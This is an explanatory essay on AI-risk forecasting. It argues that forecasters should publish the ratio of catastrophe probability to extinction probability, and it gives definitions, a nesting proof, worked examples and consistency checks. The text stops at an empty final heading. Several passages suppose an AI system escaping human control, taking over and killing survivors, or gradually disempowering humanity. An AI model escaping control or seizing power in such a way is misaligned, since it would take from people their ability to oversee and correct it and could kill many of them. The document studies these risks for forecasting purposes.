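# Why forecasters should report the ratio of catastrophe probability to extinction probability, not only a single p(doom) figure

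## What a single p(doom) figure leaves out

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to disaster for humanity. The term began as half-joking shorthand among AI researchers and the online communities around them. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and by the autumn of 2026 lawmakers and investors were arguing about it too.

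A p(doom) figure is a subjective probability. A doctor who gives a patient a 10% risk of a heart attack can base it on thousands of similar patients. We have no record of other civilizations building advanced AI, so a p(doom) reflects only how strongly one person believes in an outcome after weighing the arguments. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, calls it a best guess and collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20%, and told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Some critics would keep the numbers out of government altogether, a view summed up in the title of one essay, *AI existential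 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

"Doom" can refer to several events. Extinction means that no humans are left, or so few that the species is effectively lost. A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, for example more than 10% within five years, whether or not anyone survives. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built or used them. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, though they may go on living. These events overlap but are not the same. An engineered virus could kill two billion people while humans still control every government, and an AI system could take over and kill everyone or no one. Researchers also use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which may include a takeover that kills no one.

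A p(doom) figure depends on what counts as doom. One contributor to *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, has a p(doom) in the single digits if doom means that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone. The same person's figure is higher if doom means extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for a starting estimate by collecting sets of events to which an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might plausibly belong. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of extinction, and Freitas Groff places existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, somewhere between the two. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough, and the ordering is probably more useful than the numbers.

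The size of a disagreement between forecasters can also depend on the question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worriers differed by about 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe. Their medians were 10 points apart, at 30% and 40%, when the question also included major population declines and very low well-being and covered a thousand years.

### The argument of September 2026

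On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and gave a personal estimate of ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

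Hubinger names the event, the cause and the period, which makes this p(doom) figure unusually clear. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, adds that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worries about AI that may soon improve itself. But readers can't tell from the post how likely Hubinger thinks it is that AI kills a billion people, or four billion, and leaves the rest alive. Someone with the same extinction figure could have written the same post whether they put that probability near zero or at 50%.

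Others who joined in made slightly different predictions. Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, falls about six years before Hubinger's. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which leaves each reader to decide what is as bad as extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. If that happens, Christiano wrote, "most people could die" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). This describes a takeover that could lead to a catastrophe, and doesn't mention extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, nevertheless counts Christiano among the supporters of an extinction warning, while quoting Christiano on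 a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

A figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed in a similar way as it was reported. An interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an Axios conference in Washington on September 17, 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". In the quoted answer, Amodei doesn't mention extinction or give a date. The reporter added the explanation that p(doom) means the chance that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had used the same definition three months earlier, when it listed Amodei at 10% to 25%.

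Later writers interpreted Amodei's 25% figure in different ways. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says he estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction" within the next few decades, but in the Axios article it links to, Amodei does not tie the figure to extinction or to that period. Scribner, writing for Axios, reports a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets the phrase as covering threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applies the number to job losses and security risks.

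It is unclear from Amodei's words which reading is right. Taken literally, his 25% and 75% add up to 100% and leave no room for middling futures, so a war that killed a tenth of humanity would presumably count as going "really, really badly". In that case the 25% already includes catastrophes with survivors, and his probability of extinction is lower, perhaps much lower. But he was answering a question on stage about a term he dislikes, and he was probably not dividing up the future that carefully.

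The loose meaning of a p(doom) figure matters when someone compares it with another forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute compares Amodei's 25% with an expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, as evidence that forecasts "vary wildly". The experts were forecasting mass death by 2050. If Amodei's 25% also includes later disasters, or futures in which humans lose control but few die, then the gap reflects both disagreement and a difference between the questions, and readers can't tell how much each contributes.

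### Earlier calls for a second number

People who work on AI risk have objected that the term "p(doom)" conflates takeover, extinction, extinction through takeover and the loss of all future value, whose probabilities may differ widely. In *p(doom)* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus keeps the term for the chance that humans go extinct soon, say within a hundred years, and adds p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills about 1% or more of the population.

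Marcus thinks catastrophe is a good deal more likely than extinction. To wipe out the species, something would have to reach every person on earth, which is hard to do even deliberately. Covid killed about one person in a thousand. A nuclear war would kill a very large number of people, but Marcus doubts that it would kill everyone. A plausible catastrophe is easier to imagine. For example, people who have bet against the stock market could use AI to bring down the American power grid and internet, and the United States could wrongly blame Russia and end up in a physical war. Marcus admits that being unable to think of an extinction scenario is weak evidence that none exists, since people once failed to imagine heavier-than-air flight too. His argument therefore supports giving the two events separate probabilities more strongly than it supports any particular gap between them.

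Marcus gives no figure for either event. The essay does quote Aryeh Englander, then a University of Maryland graduate student working on estimates of both, who argues that such figures matter only insofar as they affect decisions. Englander says people with a higher p(doom) will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. That is a good reason to have a figure, but also to want more than one, because a government can use a single figure to judge how much to give up but learns little from it about where to direct its efforts.

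### Two forecasters with the same extinction figure

The proposal to publish a ratio goes one step beyond Marcus's distinction. A forecaster gives a probability of catastrophe and a probability of extinction, for the same date and the same causes, and publishes the first divided by the second:

ratio = P(catastrophe) ÷ P(extinction)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, estimate the probability of disasters caused by AI before 2100. Both put extinction at 5%, but Ada puts catastrophe at 6% and Ben puts it at 50%. Since extinction also counts as a catastrophe, subtracting the extinction figure from the catastrophe figure gives the chance of a catastrophe with survivors. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, leads to extinction.

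| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, including extinction | 6% | 50% |
| Catastrophe-to-extinction ratio | 1.2 | 10 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 1% | 45% |
| Extinction, given a catastrophe | 83% | 10% |

If Ada and Ben take "doom" to mean extinction, they give the same p(doom) and may well conclude that they agree. If "doom" also includes mass death, Ada says 6% and Ben says 50%, so they seem to disagree sharply, even though only the definition has changed.

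They also fear different things. Ada thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but that five out of six catastrophes would leave nobody alive. Her numbers most likely reflect a fear that an AI system will escape human control and either set out to kill everyone or take the resources people need to survive. Ben thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as not, but gives humanity a nine in ten chance of surviving. His numbers fit a world in which terrorists use AI to design viruses, or in which a cyberattack starts a war, as in Marcus's example.

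These estimates would lead Ada and Ben to favor different policies. Ada would put nearly everything into preventing the one disaster, through alignment research, limits on how capable AI systems may become before their makers can control them, and perhaps a halt. Ada would consider food stores and spare vaccine factories a waste, because on these numbers they could help in only a sixth of catastrophes. Ben might support some of the same limits, since 5% is a lot, but would also want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, nuclear powers to keep a working hotline, and governments to harden power grids and plan for feeding people after a collapse in trade. Such preparations are relevant to 45 of the 50 percentage points Ben assigns to catastrophe.

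How much worse one forecast is than the other depends on what one counts. Suppose that a catastrophe with survivors kills anywhere from a tenth to nearly all of the world's eight billion people. Ada's figures then imply between 410 and 480 million expected deaths, and Ben's imply between 760 million and 4 billion. Someone who cares above all about whether humanity has a future would find the forecasts about equally bad, provided that the survivors of a catastrophe can recover. A reader given only the two extinction figures could not tell that the forecasts differed.

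### Three claims behind the proposal

The case for the ratio depends on three claims, and the example proves none of them.

The most basic assumption is that forecasters should separate catastrophe from extinction at all. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questions this, arguing that on typical worldviews a person should act much the same whether a takeover by misaligned AI has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing literal extinction, because any survivors would be disempowered in either case. This seems right for people who already agree that takeover is the danger. Ada would hardly change course on learning that a takeover leaves some people alive. The argument is weaker for Ada and Ben together, because they disagree about what kind of disaster is coming, not only about how many people one kind would kill.

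Proponents also argue that the ratio exposes inconsistencies that a single p(doom) figure hides. A forecaster who puts extinction at 5% and catastrophe at 3% has a ratio below 1, which is impossible if every extinction counts as a catastrophe. A ratio of exactly 1 is a subtler problem, because it implies that no catastrophe could leave survivors, a view few people would state openly.

The boldest claim about the ratio is that a value close to 1 suggests the forecaster fears something like an AI takeover. Most disasters lose force as they spread. A virus runs short of people to infect, and a war stops when the armies can no longer fight. An AI system in control of the world, however, could keep killing until no one was left. A high ratio is weaker evidence that a forecaster does not fear takeover, because someone who expects a takeover to kill half of humanity and spare the rest will also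 have a high ratio. Neither probability covers a takeover in which nobody dies, so a forecaster who worries about that needs a third question. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about disempowerment separately.

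## How to define catastrophe and extinction so the ratio means something

Readers can compare Ada's ratio of 1.2 with Ben's ratio of 10 only because both forecasters answered the same two questions. If Ada had counted only disasters that kill half of humanity, while Ben had counted any that kill a million people, much of the difference between their ratios would come from the wording. Before estimating, a forecaster therefore has to specify what share of people must die, over how long a period, by what date, and from what causes, as well as whether ordinary deaths count and how few survivors amount to extinction.

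The definitions should rely on things that people could in principle count, such as deaths. Philosophers often define an existential catastrophe by how much value it removes from the future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, leans towards a definition of this kind, because extinction alone leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild, or a world dictatorship that never ends. Such a definition is sensible for deciding what to worry about, but it works badly in a ratio. Two forecasters who expect the same future, with the same number of deaths, could give different probabilities because one of them thinks life under the dictatorship would be tolerable.

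### How many people die, and how fast

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and skilled generalist forecasters. Its organizers set the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today, and asked about extinction separately, as one of them explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used the same threshold and period.

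Other definitions of catastrophe use different thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Covid killed roughly eight times that many people. At the other extreme, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worriers, quotes a sceptic who wrote of "60% of humanity dying".

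The choice of threshold can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 3% and gives these probabilities for disasters of different sizes, all for the same date and causes:

| Share of humanity killed within five years | Probability | Ratio | Extinction, given such a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 12% | 4 | 25% |
| At least half | 7% | 2.3 | 43% |
| At least 95% | 4% | 1.3 | 75% |

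Every row uses the same forecast: a 5% chance of a disaster that kills between a tenth and half of humanity, 3% for one that kills between half and 95%, 1% for one that kills more but leaves survivors, and 3% for extinction. Raising the threshold for catastrophe removes disasters with survivors from the numerator and doesn't change the denominator, so the ratio can only fall or stay the same. With a high enough threshold, nearly everyone's ratio is close to 1, whatever they fear. A ratio of 1.3 would suggest that the forecaster fears AI takeover if the threshold were 10%, but at 95% it is very little evidence of what they fear.

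A very low threshold has the opposite problem, because the catastrophe probability then mostly reflects common disasters rather than rare ones. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but only a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe above the 10% threshold, even if AI advances rapidly. Ten percent is a reasonable compromise. It excludes a pandemic like Covid but still includes a wide range of disasters that most people would survive, and forecasters who use it can compare their figures with existing surveys.

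The period also needs a limit, because everyone dies eventually. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year. Over 20 years this comes to 1.2 billion, or 15% of today's population, so a 10% threshold with a 20-year period would count ordinary deaths as a catastrophe. A one-year period would be too short, because a war that killed 8% of humanity in each of four successive years would never reach the threshold. Five years is long enough to include most wars and pandemics, along with the famines that follow them.

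### The end date

Without an end date, the probability of extinction from all causes is 1. As Greaves points out, humanity must die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. Every forecaster's ratio would then be 1 as well.

A very early deadline is also a problem, because it makes the ratio depend partly on how quickly disasters unfold. If the deadline is 2030, an engineered plague in 2029 might kill a third of humanity in time to count as a catastrophe, while the collapse that kills the survivors comes too late to count as extinction. This happens near any deadline, but it matters less when the deadline is far away.

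The end date also affects comparisons between forecasters. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, worried participants placed most of their probability of a bad outcome before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs over a thousand years. A question that ends in 2100 therefore captures most of the worried group's probability but only a small part of the sceptics'. The end of 2100 is still a good default because many surveys use it, but a forecaster who expects most of the danger after that should give a second pair of figures for a later date.

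### Which deaths count

A ratio for AI needs a rule for deciding when AI is the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others, which could be very different events. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and the nuclear war that follows kills three billion people. The war is AI-related, but many people would say that the bombs directly caused the deaths. Some survey respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded the main dangers outside AI as substantial in their own right. Respondents could therefore agree on the chance of a nuclear war but give different answers about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

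Whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10% makes a smaller difference. They total about 300 million over five years, nearly 4% of humanity. If they count, a disaster has to kill roughly 500 million more people to cross the threshold, rather than 800 million. The gap will probably widen as the world's population ages and more people die in a normal year.

A definition with a lower threshold must exclude ordinary deaths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a question from the 2022 tournament about a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humans within five years. The question counts only deaths caused by the pathogen. If it had counted all deaths, the answer would have been yes in every five-year period in history.

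Counting all deaths toward the 10% threshold is simpler than counting only excess deaths, because demographers can estimate how many people are alive, but nobody can say exactly how many victims of a famine would have died anyway. Counting all deaths also makes it possible to prove that extinction implies a catastrophe.

### How few survivors count as extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological meaning of extinction, under which no living human remains. By this definition, humanity would not be extinct if a few scattered people who couldn't have children survived, though the species would almost certainly die out. The 2022 tournament set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors, which is less than one in a million of the people alive today. With this threshold, no one has to confirm that there are no survivors anywhere. Moving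 the threshold from zero to 5,000 probably changes the ratio only slightly, because few disasters that kill eight billion people would leave some survivors but fewer than 5,000.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a much wider definition. Their "existential catastrophe" includes extinction, but also a population below 1 million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This covers survivors who never recover, but such an outcome is impossible to check, and a forecaster needs views about the next million years to estimate its probability.

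A definition of extinction also needs a rule for who counts as human. Greaves notes that if our descendants evolved into another species, that would not in itself be a cause for concern. Evolution won't produce a new human species by 2100, but genetic engineering might begin to. A forecaster who counts altered descendants as non-human could then classify an outcome as extinction even though nobody died early.

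Some surveys do not ask about extinction on its own. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked their guests a similar question. The table compares these definitions.

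| Definition | Where it appears | Fewest deaths that would meet it today | Use in a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% dead within five years | 2022 tournament; Forecasting Research Institute | About 800 million, including ordinary deaths if they count | Catastrophe |
| More than 60% dead | A participant's remark in Rosenberg and colleagues | About 4.8 billion | Catastrophe, once it has a period and a date |
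| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues | None | Neither |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 tournament | Nearly everyone | Extinction |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Grace and colleagues; similar wording in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders | None | Neither |

### Why extinction by 2100 implies a catastrophe

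The two events must be nested, meaning that extinction cannot happen without a catastrophe. Only then does dividing 1 by the ratio give the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. With the 10% threshold and a deadline about 75 years away, humanity cannot die out so slowly that no five-year period counts as a catastrophe.

Suppose that no catastrophe ever happens. In each five-year period, at most 10% of the people alive at the start die, so at least 90% are still alive at the end. Births can only add to that number. The population at the end of each period is therefore at least 0.9 times the population at the start, and 75 years contain 15 such periods:

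population after 75 years ≥ 0.9¹⁵ × 8 billion ≈ 0.21 × 8 billion ≈ 1.6 billion

If no five-year period killed more than 10% of the people alive at its start, at least 1.6 billion people would be alive after 75 years, though most of them would not be people alive today. So if humanity is extinct by then, at least one five-year period must have killed more than 10%. Even a steady decline from 8 billion people to 5,000 over 75 years requires the population to shrink by 61% every five years.

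The result depends on the catastrophe threshold and the time horizon. If a catastrophe had to kill more than half of humanity within five years, the population could fall to about 240,000 in 75 years without one. With a 60% threshold, it could fall to about 8,600, barely above the tournament's extinction limit of 5,000. A 95% threshold fails because the population could lose 94% of its members every five years and drop below 400 within 30 years without a catastrophe. Even with the 10% threshold, the guaranteed minimum falls below 5,000 after about 680 years, so the proof does not cover questions about the next thousand years.

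If extinction means that nobody is left, a shorter argument works for any threshold and any date. Everyone alive five years before the last death died during those five years, so 100% of humanity died within five years. But humanity might by then have been a handful of old people in a bunker, and their deaths are hardly what anyone means by a catastrophe. The argument based on 0.9¹⁵ is more useful because it shows that the decline must include at least one large loss while many people are still alive.

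### What breaks the nesting

The ratio is hard to interpret unless both probabilities cover the same period. A forecaster might put catastrophe by 2050 at 3% and extinction by 2100 at 5%. The resulting ratio of 0.6 looks impossible, but the two forecasts are consistent because humanity could die out in 2080. Moving a deadline later cannot lower the probability of an event. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the survey of AI researchers uses this rule to extend one of the survey's results, reasoning that if the chance of extinction or disempowerment is 5% within a hundred years, it is presumably at least 5% over all time. The rule gives a minimum probability for the later date, but not the actual figure.

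The ratio is also distorted when the two questions rest on different assumptions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, borrowed the researchers' wording but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Among 89 people who answered before and after a talk by Soares, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Dividing a catastrophe forecast by that 70% is valid only if the forecast rests on the same assumption, because regulation might prevent many of the disasters.

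A less obvious mistake is to judge the cause separately for each event. Suppose that soot from the false-alarm war blocks out the sun, and everyone who survived the first three billion deaths dies too. One panel of judges might rule that nuclear weapons, not AI, caused the catastrophe. Another might rule that AI caused the extinction, because humanity would still exist if the AI system had worked. There would then be an AI-caused extinction without an AI-caused catastrophe. The proof can't prevent this, even when every death is counted, because its arithmetic doesn't cover causes. The forecaster has to use the same rule to decide what caused each event.

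Leaving out ordinary deaths also weakens the proof. If people stopped having children, humanity could die out from old age without a single unusual death. This would take more than a century, so it hardly matters for a question that ends in 2100, but it could matter a lot for one with no deadline.

The largest break comes from counting disempowerment as doom. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

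P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without one)

The last term is zero for extinction by 2100 when the events are nested. It may be large for disempowerment, because people could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems and lose the ability to take them back while remaining healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a forecaster can't omit this term without explicitly assuming it is zero.

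### Why a bundled question gives an unreadable ratio

Cleo and Dan both put catastrophe at 12% and "extinction or disempowerment" at 10%. All of Cleo's 10% is extinction. Dan puts extinction at 1% and gives the other 9% to a takeover in which few people die. Dividing 12% by 10% gives each of them a ratio of 1.2, but the ratio of catastrophe to extinction is 1.2 for Cleo and 12 for Dan. A reader who saw only the combined figure would conclude that Dan expects most catastrophes to kill everyone, when he expects eleven in twelve to leave survivors. If Dan raised his probability of a takeover with few deaths to 20%, the ratio based on his combined figure would fall below 1, even though he had made no error.

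In one published survey, the 59 AI safety leaders who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore combines different events, in proportions that vary from person to person.

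The survey of AI researchers shows that small changes in a bundled question can matter a lot. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. Asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another 661 answered a narrower question, about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Their estimates should not have been higher, because the wider event includes the narrower one. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the most likely explanation is that naming a specific danger made it easier to imagine. But this effect alone could double or halve the ratio's denominator, so the same people should answer both the catastrophe and extinction questions, and should see them together.

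Bundling different outcomes together can also distort the ratio's numerator, the probability of catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming current practices continue. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five and described mass harm that "could kill millions". But the experts could rate an outcome as catastrophic without expecting any deaths. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, they considered ten areas of harm, including financial loss, democratic norms and privacy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would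 pass $100 billion in five years, though AI would be responsible for only some of them.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their scale may not match in severity. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A common scale like theirs is defensible for comparing risks as different as fraud and bioweapons. But it doesn't work as half of a catastrophe-to-extinction ratio, because nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% involves mass death.

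### A recommended pair of questions

A forecaster who wants a readable ratio for AI could answer these two questions together:

> What is the probability of a catastrophe, defined as a period of five years or less, ending before January 1, 2101, in which more than 10% of the humans alive at its start die from any cause, and in which 10% or fewer would have died without AI?

> Extinction: What is the probability that such a catastrophe happens and causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before January 1, 2101?

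"Humans" here includes genetically engineered descendants. The phrase "such a catastrophe" makes extinction a subset of catastrophe by definition, and it means the forecaster has to judge AI's role only once. To cover disasters from any cause, the forecaster can drop the final clause of the catastrophe question and the words "as a result", but disempowerment still needs its own question.

The test of what would have happened without AI is broad enough to include the war that began with a false alarm, and perhaps a war between countries racing to build better AI. Forecasters who find this too broad can require that AI systems, or people using them as weapons, kill the victims directly. They should write this narrower test into the catastrophe question, and it will then apply to the extinction question too.

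## How to use the ratio to check a forecast for consistency

Anyone who answers both the catastrophe question and the extinction question has also answered a third, usually without noticing: if a catastrophe happens, how likely is it to end in extinction? The answer follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(catastrophe and extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

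When the events are nested, every extinction is also a catastrophe, so the left side is simply the probability of extinction. Dividing both sides by the probability of catastrophe gives

P(extinction, given a catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe) = 1 ÷ ratio

People often have firmer views on this third question than on the other two. Someone may have little idea whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, but still have an opinion on whether a virus could reach every inhabited island, or whether an AI system that had taken over would hunt down survivors. The check compares those opinions with the result of the division. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes a more general form of the same rule among ten tests for AI systems that make forecasts.

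### The procedure

1. Write down the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, for the same date and the same causes. If extinction is the higher of the two, correct that first.
2. Divide the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure, which is the same as inverting the ratio.
3. Answer the conditional question afresh. Suppose that a catastrophe has happened, and estimate the chance that it ends in extinction.
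4. Compare this answer with the result of step 2.
5. If they are far apart, revise whichever of the three figures has the weakest support, and work out the others again.

The third step is useful only if its answer is independent of the second step's. A forecaster who has just calculated 40% will tend to find reasons for something near 40%, so it helps to leave a few days between the steps or let a colleague do the division. People can also give very different answers about tiny probabilities depending on whether a question asks for percentages or odds.

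The forecaster also has to consider every possible cause of a catastrophe, because the conditional probability is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks only of nuclear war, because it is the easiest to picture, has estimated the conditional probability for nuclear war alone.

A forecaster can also start from the ratio by asking how many times more likely a catastrophe is than extinction. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites earlier research in which probabilities derived from relative judgments of this kind had an advantage over direct estimates.

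### A worked example

If a forecaster puts catastrophe at 10% and extinction at 4%, the ratio is 2.5, which implies that 40% of catastrophes would end in extinction. If the same forecaster is then asked directly how often a catastrophe would leave no survivors and says 1 in 50, that answer is inconsistent with the forecast.

A forecaster who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 4% chance of extinction can't also hold that only one catastrophe in 50 would end in extinction. At that ratio, a 4% chance of extinction would require a 200% chance of catastrophe (4% ÷ 2%), which is impossible. The forecaster has to revise either the 4% or the 1 in 50, and the 10% is compatible with either one alone.

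| Figures the forecaster keeps | Figure that has to change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe 10%, extinction 4% | Extinction, given a catastrophe | 40%, up from 2% |
| Catastrophe 10%, extinction given a catastrophe 2% | Extinction | 0.2%, down from 4% |
| Extinction 4%, extinction given a catastrophe 2% | Catastrophe | 200%, which is impossible |

The forecaster can't tell from the arithmetic which figure is wrong, and has to remember where each one came from. Perhaps the 4% came from reading about AI takeover and the 1 in 50 from imagining a pandemic. Each could be a reasonable estimate for the disaster the forecaster had in mind, and the mistake was to apply it to all disasters.

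If the forecaster's figures conflict, the best solution is to split the 10% chance of catastrophe by cause. Suppose 7 percentage points come from wars and pandemics that AI helps cause, 1 in 100 of which would end in extinction, and 3 points come from AI takeovers, half of which would. The chance of extinction is then 0.07% + 1.5%, or about 1.6%. The chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is about 16%, and the ratio is a little over 6. The forecaster has replaced both of the conflicting figures, but can now give a reason for the new ones.

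Averaging 40% and 2% to get 21% would be easier, and an extinction figure of 2.1% would then make the forecast consistent. But this would be a worse fix, because the forecaster would have no reason to believe either 21% or 2.1%.

### Impossible figures and surprising ones

Some sets of figures are impossible whatever the world is like. A forecaster who puts catastrophe at 3% and extinction at 5% would, if willing to bet at those odds, lose money for certain. An opponent could pay the forecaster $3 for a ticket worth $100 if a catastrophe happens, and sell the forecaster a ticket worth $100 if extinction happens for $5. The opponent is $2 ahead, and can't lose it again, because any extinction that requires a payment on the second ticket also triggers a payment on the first. (Nobody would be around to collect, but the example is about the logic of the odds.)

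Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that such an opponent could guarantee. This separates small errors from large ones, which matters because nobody's estimates are perfectly stable. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is not badly flawed. They count a forecast as inconsistent once the error is about as large as giving the Democrats and Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. When checking a ratio, a gap between 40% and 30% is probably noise, but a gap between 40% and 2% is not.

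Other ratios are surprising but possible. Ada's ratio of 1.2 implies that five in six catastrophes would leave nobody alive. Many people would find this hard to believe, but to show that it is wrong they would need an argument about viruses, wars or AI systems, not just probabilities. The 10% and 4% in the worked example are also possible together, and the contradiction appeared only when the forecaster added 1 in 50. If the forecaster really believes 40%, a reader who thinks the right answer is 1 in 50 disagrees with the forecast but hasn't found an inconsistency in it.

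### Checks across causes

A forecaster who gives separate figures for AI, nuclear war and disease can also check that they fit the total. The total probability of catastrophe must be at least the probability for the most likely cause and at most the sum of the probabilities for all causes. The same limits apply to extinction.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey passes this test. Assuming rapid AI progress, that expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67%.

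Tamay's *A Global Catastrophe This Century* estimates the total chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 95% of humanity, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. For each cause, Tamay multiplied the chance that it produces a catastrophe by the chance that such a catastrophe kills that many people. Adding the results gave 3.67%. This sum double-counts futures in which two causes each produce such a disaster, so Tamay also calculated the total as if the causes were independent, which gave 3.64%. The total could not be lower than 2.6%, the figure for AI, the largest single cause.

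Tamay then suggests that 3.67% is probably closer to the truth, because one disaster can make another more likely. This seems backwards. If the probability for each cause stays the same and disasters tend to occur together, more futures contain two of them, and the share with at least one goes down. The total should therefore be somewhat below 3.64%.

Double counting matters more for catastrophes than for extinction, because humanity can suffer both a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered plague in 2060 but can die out only once. A forecaster who assigns every extinction to one main cause can add up the extinction probabilities across causes. Adding up the catastrophe probabilities counts a future with two catastrophes twice, which makes the total, and therefore the ratio, too high.

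A published total can also fail the test through carelessness. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that also draws on Metaculus, gives a 3.39% chance that AI alone causes near-extinction by 2100, in a table updated in September 2023. The text below the table puts near-extinction from all causes at about 1.9%, which is impossible because the total can't be lower than the figure for AI alone. This is probably because the text dates from June 2022, when the figure for AI was 1.56%, and nobody updated it when the table changed.

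### Checks across dates

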